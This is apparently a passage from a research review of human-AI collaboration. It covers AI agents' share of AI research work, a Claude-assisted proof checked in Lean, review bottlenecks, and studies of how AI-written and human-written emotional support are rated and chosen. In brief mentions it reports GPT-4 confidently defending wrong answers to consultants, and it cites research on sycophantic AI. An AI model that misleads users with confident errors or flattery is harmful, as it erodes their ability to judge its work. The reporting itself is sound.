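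The Procter & Gamble data also show some of this convergence. Proposals that people wrote with AI were more similar in meaning than those written without it. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues also found that AI didn't narrow the quality gap between a participant's best and worst ideas, but ideas can differ in quality and still have similar content.

The tasks also differed. Proposing a new toothbrush requires technical and commercial knowledge, and an AI can supply whichever the person lacks. Anyone can think of uses for a brick, so the AI's knowledge adds less, and a second person brings their own experiences.

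The Penn State study also had no AI-only condition. Neither study can therefore be compared directly with the meta-analytic average, which measures human–AI pairs against the better of the human or the AI working alone.

### Who does what in AI research

AI companies use their own systems heavily, and some publish figures on the results. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reports on its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

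AI agents' average success rate hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of the time at writing complex inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

These are success rates on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so agents aren't doing 46% of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, the rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve. If they gave better agents harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement.

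An agent can save time even if it usually fails. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person spends *c* hours instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. Handing it over takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which is less than *T* whenever

*c* < *pT*

For a task that would take a person three hours, the limits are:

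| Chance that the agent succeeds | Most time worth spending on instructions and checking |
|---|---|
| 79% (the rate for monitoring training runs) | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| 46% (the overall rate) | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 25% (the rate for inference code) | 45 minutes |

This assumes that the person always notices a failure. If some go unnoticed, the resulting errors cause further losses. It also leaves out the price of running the agent. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

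Agent labour has grown quickly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June 2026 agents were still putting in less effort than people. These figures measure input, however, and much of the agents' effort may go into failed attempts.

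Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to a figure the company published in October. Both can be true because a person may direct a change in which AI writes nearly every line. The 88% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% because it covers code changes of any size, whereas OpenAI's figure covers tasks of a certain length.

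Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said AI's help in building newer AI systems was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

People may keep the steering role partly because agents are still weak at generating new research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique that would match the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen. The human technique was a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of its gain, although they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing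 time. These early results cover a single technique, so agents may do better or worse on others.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a person and an AI have worked together even on the hard ideas. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line.

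Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge said he guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By this account, Alpöge contributed most by choosing a direction and Claude by completing the argument.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A small program accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms or steps already accepted, so one invalid step would make the check fail. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

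A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 47,000 hours, or more than twenty working years, to read 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, which would take about five weeks at the same pace. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, along with a more general result that the proof also establishes.

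The computer check removes most of the difficulty people had in earlier experiments with judging whether an AI's answer was right. Nobody needs to trust Claude's reasoning, or Alpöge's, to accept the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing extra. The statement is short, so this is manageable even when the proof is enormous. Understanding why the proof works is a separate task.

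The case is clear evidence that a mathematician with AI can do what mathematicians without it had failed to do for 167 years. Whether it is complementarity depends on what Claude would have achieved without Alpöge's guidance, which we can't tell from a single joint effort. The account of who contributed what also comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### More to check

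Few kinds of work have an automatic checker like Lean. Elsewhere, people have to read or test what an AI produces, and this checking takes up more of their time as the AI works faster.

Suppose writing a program takes 60 hours and checking it takes 40. If AI makes the writing five times as fast, the project takes 12 + 40 = 52 hours, and checking grows from 40% of the total time to 77%. Even if the writing took no time, the project would still take 40 hours, so speeding up the writing alone can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast. Help Net Security describes the same constraint on AI research, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

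Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

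If AI raises the number of hypotheses a laboratory's scientists propose from four to six a month, but the laboratory can test only four, its backlog will grow by two a month. The scientists will still run better experiments than before if they can tell which four are most promising. Otherwise, the extra hypotheses are of little use. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and can't show which case is more common.

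In programming, a colleague usually reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise.

Suppose each developer used to review ten changes a week at 20 minutes each. If the number of changes doubled, each developer's weekly review time would rise from 3 hours 20 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes, unless reviewers spent less time on each change or passed some of the work to AI.

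The steady reversal rate is only partly reassuring. With twice as many changes, the same rate means about twice as many reversals. The rate also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, since a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem with it. And because the company had asked for twice the output, developers may have split their work into smaller changes, in which case the amount of useful software would have risen less than the number of pull requests.

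### Is the usual way of dividing work the best one?

Consultants who use AI settle into different habits. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants, who had to recommend one of a company's brands and write a memo to its chief executive. Nobody told the consultants how to divide the work. They fell into three groups:

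| Name | Share | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI on every part of the task, questioning its output |
| Centaurs | 14% | Kept control of the analysis and used the AI for selected parts |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave the AI the data and instructions, and accepted its work with few or no edits |

Centaurs chose the right brand most often, and both they and the cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, then believed it when it confidently defended a wrong answer. Explanations had misled people in a similar way in the experiments on AI advice.

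Candelon and colleagues also report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs learned to work with AI, and self-automators did neither. People are unlikely to gain or lose much expertise in one task, so this is better read as a difference in what they practised.

Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage the centaurs' approach when accuracy matters most. But the consultants chose their own approach, and those who were already better at the analysis may have been more likely to keep control of it. They might have done just as well working as cyborgs, and a weaker analyst told to work like a centaur might do worse than one who accepts the AI's answer. There were also only about 34 centaurs. To find out which approach works best, researchers would have to assign consultants to approaches at random.

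The figures from AI companies have the same limitation. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks should take them over entirely if researchers succeed at 70%, but perhaps not if they succeed at 95%, and OpenAI's success rates for agents don't show which is true. A low success rate also doesn't mean that people should keep the work. An agent that writes usable inference code a quarter of the time can still be worth trying if bad attempts are quick to spot. Google DeepMind's 88% could reflect a real need for human guidance, or company rules and habits that are no longer necessary because the AI has improved.

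The Procter & Gamble experiment is much better evidence because it assigned participants at random, but only about the four arrangements it compared. Its data hint at a fifth, in which people come up with ideas using AI and then choose among them in pairs without it. Participants first wrote five short ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because the five they chose from were better.

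This suggests using AI to come up with ideas, then having two people choose among them without AI. Nobody in the experiment worked that way, and it might not combine the two advantages, because the pairs who chose well were judging their own ideas. They might find it harder to rank an AI's ideas.

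## How emotional support from AI and from people is rated

Researchers mostly measure emotional support by asking readers how empathic a message seems. In many early comparisons, researchers hid the author from readers, so the studies measured how ratings depend on who wrote the message (the source effect) but not on who readers are told wrote it (the label effect).

### Four combinations of author and label

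Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tested how a reply's actual author and its named author each affect ratings of its empathy. They took 65 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers varied which author they named, regardless of who had written the reply.

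| | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| Source effect | 0.97 | 1.07 | |

On average, replies written by ChatGPT were rated about 1.0 point higher than those written by physicians, and labeling a reply as a physician's added 0.3. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT's replies when readers thought a physician had written them. With truthful labels, ChatGPT's lead was 0.72 points (3.30 against 2.58), which is the authorship effect minus the label effect. The label affected trust ratings (0.36 points) about twice as much as quality ratings (0.19).

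The label effect is less certain than the source effect. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and remembered whether they had been told the author was a physician or a chatbot. That left 978 people in the "physician" groups and 476 in the "chatbot" groups. If people in the "chatbot" groups failed the checks more often, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label. This is less of a concern for the source effect, because the groups that read ChatGPT's and physicians' replies were almost equal in size.

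### The pooled results

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review the wider literature in *AI-Generated Empathy* and find the same two opposing effects. Readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but they rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. A companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, treats the two effects as separate questions.

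*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled source effect of Hedges' *g* = 0.54, with AI replies rated higher than human ones. All 19 pooled effects favoured AI. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

The gap looks larger in health care. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 studies that compared ChatGPT's written replies with those of doctors, nurses and other staff. Raters scored ChatGPT's replies 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% CI 0.54 to 1.20), which corresponds to a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a human one. The lead was 1.03 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the older GPT-3.5, though the difference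 between the two models could be due to chance.

The studies' results ranged from a 2.08 lead for GPT-4 in replies to patients' complaints to a 0.99 lead for dermatologists over GPT-3.5. A second dermatology study, which Howcroft and colleagues couldn't include in their pooled analysis, also favoured the doctors.

Part of the AI's lead may come from weak human comparisons. In most of the studies, clinicians answered one-off questions, often from strangers on public forums. In only two studies were clinicians replying to their own patients with access to the patients' records. GPT-4 led by 0.48 in one of these, and dermatologists led by 0.99 in the other.

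How researchers measure empathy may also matter. Only one of the 15 studies used a validated questionnaire, and it found a lead of 0.15 for AI, the smallest of any pooled result in AI's favour. Three studies are too few to settle either point, but they are a reason not to expect a lead of 0.87 in an ordinary clinic. Another review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found AI's replies at least as empathic as physicians' in most of its eight studies, but it draws on some of the same experiments.

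### When only the label differs

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by AI. Those who were told that a person wrote the reply found it more empathic and supportive than those who were told that AI wrote it, and they reported more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading it.

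The effect was modest, at 0.34 standard deviations in the first study. Zhao (2025) repeated that study with a newer model and 272 participants in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* and found an effect of 0.47. The two estimates are compatible, given the replication's small size.

Rubin and colleagues also asked which part of empathy the label affects. They prompted the AI to write replies that stressed understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label. They rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern in people's ratings of a single reply. The label clearly affected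 how much the writer seemed to share their feelings and care, but its effect on perceived understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance.

This pattern makes sense if people believe a machine can work out what someone feels but can't feel it or care. Another explanation, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people may value empathy partly because it takes the giver time, attention and emotional energy. A chatbot gives up none of these when it expresses concern. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a machine that can't care also can't make an effort out of care.

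Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a supposedly human reply also rated that reply as less empathic. The researchers didn't assign these suspicions at random, so the reply itself may have caused both the suspicion and the low rating. Zhao's smaller study found no clear sign that suspicion mattered.

### Relationship advice

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found much weaker label effects. They used 50 pieces of advice written by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. Each participant rated five, all under the same label. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 from the first experiment, which had 641 participants, and leaves out a third group that saw no label.

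| | Human-written, labelled "human" | Human-written, labelled "AI" | AI-written, labelled "human" | AI-written, labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Understands feelings | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Shares feelings | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Wants to help | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher on everything except sharing feelings, where the difference between human and AI texts could be due to chance. All eight differences in ratings between labels favoured the "human" label, but none passed the researchers' strict test for statistical significance. The pattern suggests a small effect that the experiment couldn't establish, although it is weaker evidence than eight separate studies would be because the same participants gave all the ratings.

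One likely reason is that the label was easy to miss. Of the 931 people who started, 288 couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded them, so they didn't directly weaken the result. But if almost a third missed or forgot the label, it probably made little impression on many of the others, and some who passed the recall test may have guessed.

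The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. Failures on the recall test fell from 31% to 17%. The label's effect on overall quality rose from about 0.17 points to 0.31, and its effect on sharing feelings rose from about 0.13 to 0.33. Both effects were now statistically significant, while the effect on wanting to help narrowly missed significance. The two significant effects are still small (the researchers calculated them as 0.26 and 0.21 standard deviations), but they are closer to Rubin and colleagues' results, in which the label also affected ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding.

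Participants also had less at stake, because they judged advice to somebody else about an imaginary break-up, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants received replies to their own troubles. Whether the writer cares probably matters more to someone who wants to be cared for. The texts were unusual too, because GPT-4 was instructed to sound human and the researchers chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human.

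Festor and colleagues also suggest that people may have become used to AI and stopped rating it lower because of the label. Zhao's replication counts against this, because it found a label effect in late 2025 at least as large as the original. The evidence favours the simpler explanation that the label matters when people notice it and have a reason to care.

### What happens with truthful labels

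People who use a chatbot for support usually know what it is, so ratings of truthfully labelled replies are the most relevant to everyday use. With truthful labels, Ruben and colleagues' participants still rated ChatGPT's replies well above physicians'. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, truthfully labelled AI advice scored 0.27 points higher than truthfully labelled human advice on quality and 0.40 higher on understanding, but 0.23 lower on sharing feelings.

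*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but an AI label reduced the feeling. When both kinds of reply were labelled truthfully, they scored about the same. The outcome therefore depends on how good the human replies are. AI's lead over a hurried physician on a forum is large enough to remain despite the label effect, but AI may have no lead over a more attentive writer.

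The effect of a label also depends on what people would have assumed without it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants rated an AI system with or without a plain notice that it was AI. The notice made no measurable difference to how understood, validated and cared for they felt, probably because they already knew they were dealing with AI. Labeling a chatbot as AI is therefore different from revealing that AI wrote a message the reader thought came from a friend.

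### What readers may be responding to

Ruben and colleagues had eleven research assistants, who didn't know that AI was involved, score the replies for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. ChatGPT's replies also showed more signs of listening (2.41 against 1.56), used more collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and validated the patient's feelings more (1.81 against 1.19). Physicians gave more direct instructions, and both used about the same amount of jargon.

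Longer replies may help AI seem unhurried. Howcroft and colleagues cite two studies that linked longer AI replies to higher empathy ratings. In one, ChatGPT's full replies clearly outscored those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief replies did not. Length can't fully explain AI's higher ratings, though. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, people wrote 234 words on average and Llama 3.1 wrote 147, yet readers who didn't know who or what had written each reply still rated Llama's more empathic (4.14 out of 5, against 3.71 for the human replies).

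Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the replies are put together. They identified ten "tactics" that a supportive writer can use:

- expressing emotion, encouraging the person, or validating their feelings
- paraphrasing what they said, offering information, suggesting a new way to see the situation, or disclosing a similar experience
- giving advice, offering practical help, or asking questions

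Three people each coded the same 100 replies, marking the phrases that used each tactic. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them then coded the rest. The researchers gave each tactic a letter, wrote each reply as a string of letters, and searched for a pattern that fitted as many replies as possible.

The pattern they found may open with an expression of emotion such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". Paraphrasing and validation follow, in any order and perhaps with encouragement, and then advice and information tied back to the person's situation. After that, the reply alternates between reassurance and more advice. A reply that stops early also counts if it follows the pattern up to that point.

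For example, a reply fits the template if it says sorry, restates the problem, calls the person's anger understandable and suggests talking to a manager. A reply that opens with "the same thing happened to me" doesn't fit, because the template doesn't include sharing one's own experience.

The first study used 101 Reddit posts, with 290 replies from 27 people with psychology degrees or similar training and 303 from three language models. The second used 1,000 posts, with replies from newer models and popular Reddit comments, and a language model coded the replies. The researchers built the template on the first set of replies and tested it on the second.

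| Who wrote the replies | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| People with psychology training | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| *Second study* | | |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

The template is flexible, since it uses seven of the ten tactics and lets them repeat. It describes the order of tactics in a reply, so two replies can fit it without sharing any sentences. Self-disclosure also explains much of the gap between models and Reddit users. About 68% of the Reddit comments disclosed something about the writer's own life, and a reply that does so near the start can't match the template. The models in the first study never made such disclosures.

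The instructions may also have contributed. The models had to write as a "peer supporter" in 100 to 150 words, whereas the psychology graduates wrote as a close friend with no word limit. Each model is also, in a sense, a single writer, and one person answering 101 posts might settle into a routine too. But the models came from three different developers and still settled into much the same routine, whereas the 27 people did not.

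Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains why people like AI's replies. This is plausible, because Ruben and colleagues' coders also found more validation and paraphrasing in ChatGPT's replies. But well-liked replies could share a template without the template being the reason people like them. A direct test would compare ratings of human replies that do and don't fit the template, or of replies that people were asked to write with and without it.

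### Is it only an average of human writing?

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) gives a more deflationary account of AI's success, comparing it to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock fair. Their average was closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses because people's errors cancelled out.

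Something similar could happen with consolation. Suppose ten people write to a grieving friend. One is too brisk, one talks mostly about themselves and one gives unwanted advice, but nearly all say that they are sorry and that grief takes time. A message that keeps only what most of them share will leave out these lapses, and readers may prefer it to most of the originals. Language models learn from the writing of very many people, so comparing a model with one person is like comparing a crowd's average with one guess.

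Some of the template results support this view. In the first study, the models used the tactics in almost the same order of frequency as the people with psychology training (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), but the models varied less. The lack of self-disclosure in the models' replies doesn't fit a simple average, because an average of supportive Reddit comments would contain a good deal of it. Developers also adjust models after initial training, partly by using people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the models towards what people like and away from what is typical.

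Ong, whose review documents AI's advantage, hardly disputes Thornton's main point. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Ong says that AI "has learned all the right things to say" and calls its empathy a shadow of the human kind. The two accounts are compatible because Thornton explains the high ratings without denying them. If Thornton is right, a reader may still prefer the AI's message to one from a single stranger, but that preference is not evidence that AI has an ability people lack. A fairer test would compare the AI's reply with one written by several people together.

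Thornton also compares empathic AI to a placebo, a treatment without an active ingredient that can still make people feel better. Thornton argues that even clear benefits may not justify using empathic AI, which is a moral claim that higher ratings can't refute.

### One message, often judged by a stranger

In all 15 of Howcroft and colleagues' studies, observers such as clinicians, students or other patients rated empathy in place of the person who had asked. Health professionals and their patients are known to rate empathy differently. There is better evidence from recipients for the label effect, because Rubin and colleagues' participants judged replies to their own experiences.

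Most raters also saw only one written message per problem. A reply that asks a question is likely to get little credit in this format, though a question may be the best first response to someone whose situation is unclear. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for more information, and the models in the first template study asked questions in only about 1% to 11% of their replies. Raters also can't notice repetition when they see a single message. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the template after several conversations, so a regular user might come to rate the same kind of reply lower.

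Empathy ratings may partly reflect a general good impression. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern as ratings of empathy. The study didn't assess whether the medical advice was correct, so a warm reply with a dangerous error could have scored well on all of them.

A high rating does not show that the writer feels anything. Festor and colleagues asked raters whether the writer seemed to experience similar emotions or situations to the person seeking advice. GPT-4's texts, written under instructions to sound human, scored about 3.3 out of 5, close to the 3.4 for texts written by people.

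*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people often choose a human even when they rate AI's empathy higher, so ratings don't show whose support people want. Ratings are also weak evidence of lasting benefit. Someone can give a reply the top rating and be just as lonely that evening, or resent a friend's blunt advice and be grateful for it a month later.

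## How people and AI share emotional support in practice

People may rate an AI's replies highly and still prefer to take their troubles to a person. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht tested this in four experiments, reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or an AI should answer each one, knowing that they would later receive real replies to two of them.

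| Participants and situations | People | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adults, imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Students, imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Students, imagined situations, selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Online adults, own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings are for empathy, and the first row also includes how comforted, validated and cared for participants felt. The AI's lead was smallest in the third experiment, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other writers whose replies had scored well for empathy.

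The preference for people was consistent but mild. If every student in the second experiment had chosen the human deck with the same 57.8% chance on each of the 20 turns, about 69% would have chosen it on more than half the turns, 14% on exactly half and 18% on fewer. The actual figures were 69%, 14% and 16%. Most students therefore probably leaned slightly towards a person and tried both decks, rather than dividing into a group that wanted AI and a group that avoided it. Individuals differed more in the other experiments, and about a quarter of the online adults mostly chose AI.

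The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were also willing to wait a substantial time for a human reply.

In all four experiments, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than the human ones, although one proposed reason for preferring people is that human empathy takes effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort also got higher ratings, so effort may still matter to people.

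Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen for that situation, so the AI's high ratings came from times when people wanted an AI reply. The ratings might have been lower if the researchers had given AI replies to people who wanted human ones.

### When people don't get the partner they wanted

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, told participants which kind they had, and gave each pair five minutes to chat by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. It had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic. The main analysis covers 944 people who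 shared an experience.

This time most people chose the AI, 70% in the first experiment and 63% in the second, possibly because they expected less judgment from it. On a seven-point scale, those who chose the AI expected it to be 1.9 points less judgmental than a human stranger and almost as supportive. Those who chose a person expected 2.2 points more support from the person and no difference in judgment. Fear of judgment is probably stronger when talking live to a stranger than when picking a card.

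In a separate study, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would choose a human or AI to discuss personal issues with, without specifying that the human was a stranger. Participants could choose both, and 82% chose a human while 25% chose AI. People's preference therefore depends a good deal on which human they have in mind.

Random assignment made it possible to compare an AI partner with a human one among people who had wanted the same thing. The table shows how many points higher the AI conversations scored:

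| Rating | People who wanted AI | People who wanted a person |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | no clear difference |
| Enjoyment | 1.09 | no clear difference |
| Wish to continue | 1.15 | no clear difference |
| Satisfaction | 1.22 | 0.52 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from people who had wanted it. People who had wanted a person were also more satisfied with the AI, so "only when chosen" slightly overstates the finding. This difference was statistically significant only when Shi and colleagues combined the two experiments.

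People who choose AI probably already think well of it, and this affects how they experience its replies. That seems to explain the pattern better than getting their wish does. If getting their wish were the reason, people who wanted a human partner and got one should have rated the conversation higher than people who got a human partner but had wanted AI, but they didn't.

Shi and colleagues checked whether the AI had behaved differently with people who had wanted it by having a language model score the empathy in its messages. The average was practically the same for both groups, which makes it more likely that the difference lay in how people received the replies. But the check covered only empathy. People who wanted AI may have confided more and so received replies that suited them better in other ways.

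The human partners also set a modest standard, since they were other survey participants who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. A friend who knew the person's history might have done much better with both groups.

### How a conversation changes the next choice

After the chat, participants chose again between an AI and a human stranger for a future conversation. Among those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that one experience of support affects where people look for it next.

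The gap seems to come mostly from the people who talked to a human. By the researchers' counts, about 62% of them had wanted AI beforehand, and that share fell by about 17 points after the conversation. Among those who talked to the AI, about 68% had wanted it beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. This comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently and no group went without a conversation. But it suggests that talking to a stranger for five minutes changed more people's preferences than talking to an AI for the same time.

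People who talked to a human found their partner 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, while those who talked to the AI revised the same belief by 0.5 points. The AI changed beliefs about support more, raising them by 1.1 points. People who had wanted a human partner and got one received 0.7 points less support than they had expected.

Evidence of longer-lasting changes comes from that separate study, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The table shows whom they would choose for discussing personal issues, before and after:

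| Daily topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT makes people more willing to confide in AI and less inclined to choose a human. The groups differed somewhat at the start, and the researchers adjusted for that. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so it can't compare using ChatGPT with not using it. The study began with 2,539 people, but the results describe only those who kept up a daily task for a month. The results also reflect what people said they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turned to.

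Other findings from the study are only correlations. For example, participants whose feelings ChatGPT had often validated were more likely to choose AI at the end. The validation may have persuaded them, or people who were already starting to like ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation.

### AI suggestions for peer supporters

An AI can also help in the background while a person gives the support. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform for mental health. All participants had brief training in empathy, then each wrote replies to ten real posts, none of them about suicide or self-harm. One group could also get help from an AI tool called HAILEY.

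HAILEY used the original post and the supporter's draft to suggest new sentences to add or replacements for existing ones. If someone wrote that their job was getting more stressful and the supporter's draft began "Don't worry!", the tool might propose "It must be a real struggle!" instead. The supporter wrote the first draft, decided whether to ask for suggestions, and could accept, rewrite or ignore them.

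Other TalkLife users then compared replies from the two groups and modestly preferred the AI-assisted ones. They found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. A separate program scored the replies for empathy from 0 to 6. The average was 19.6% higher with AI (1.77 versus 1.48), but both averages are low for that scale.

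The AI helped most where people were struggling:

| Supporters | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found writing replies difficult | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

The gap between the two kinds of supporter shrank from 0.35 to 0.05. But participants reported the difficulty only at the end, so having the AI may have affected who reported it. Experience is a better measure because participants reported it at the start. Scores rose by 34% among people new to peer support and by 13% among the rest.

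Most supporters treated the AI as optional. Among those whose habits Sharma and colleagues could classify, 22% never consulted it and fewer than 3% always consulted it and used what it suggested. Some took an idea from a suggestion and put it in their own words. Those who never consulted the AI wrote the least empathic replies, but they had chosen not to use it and may also have put less effort into the task.

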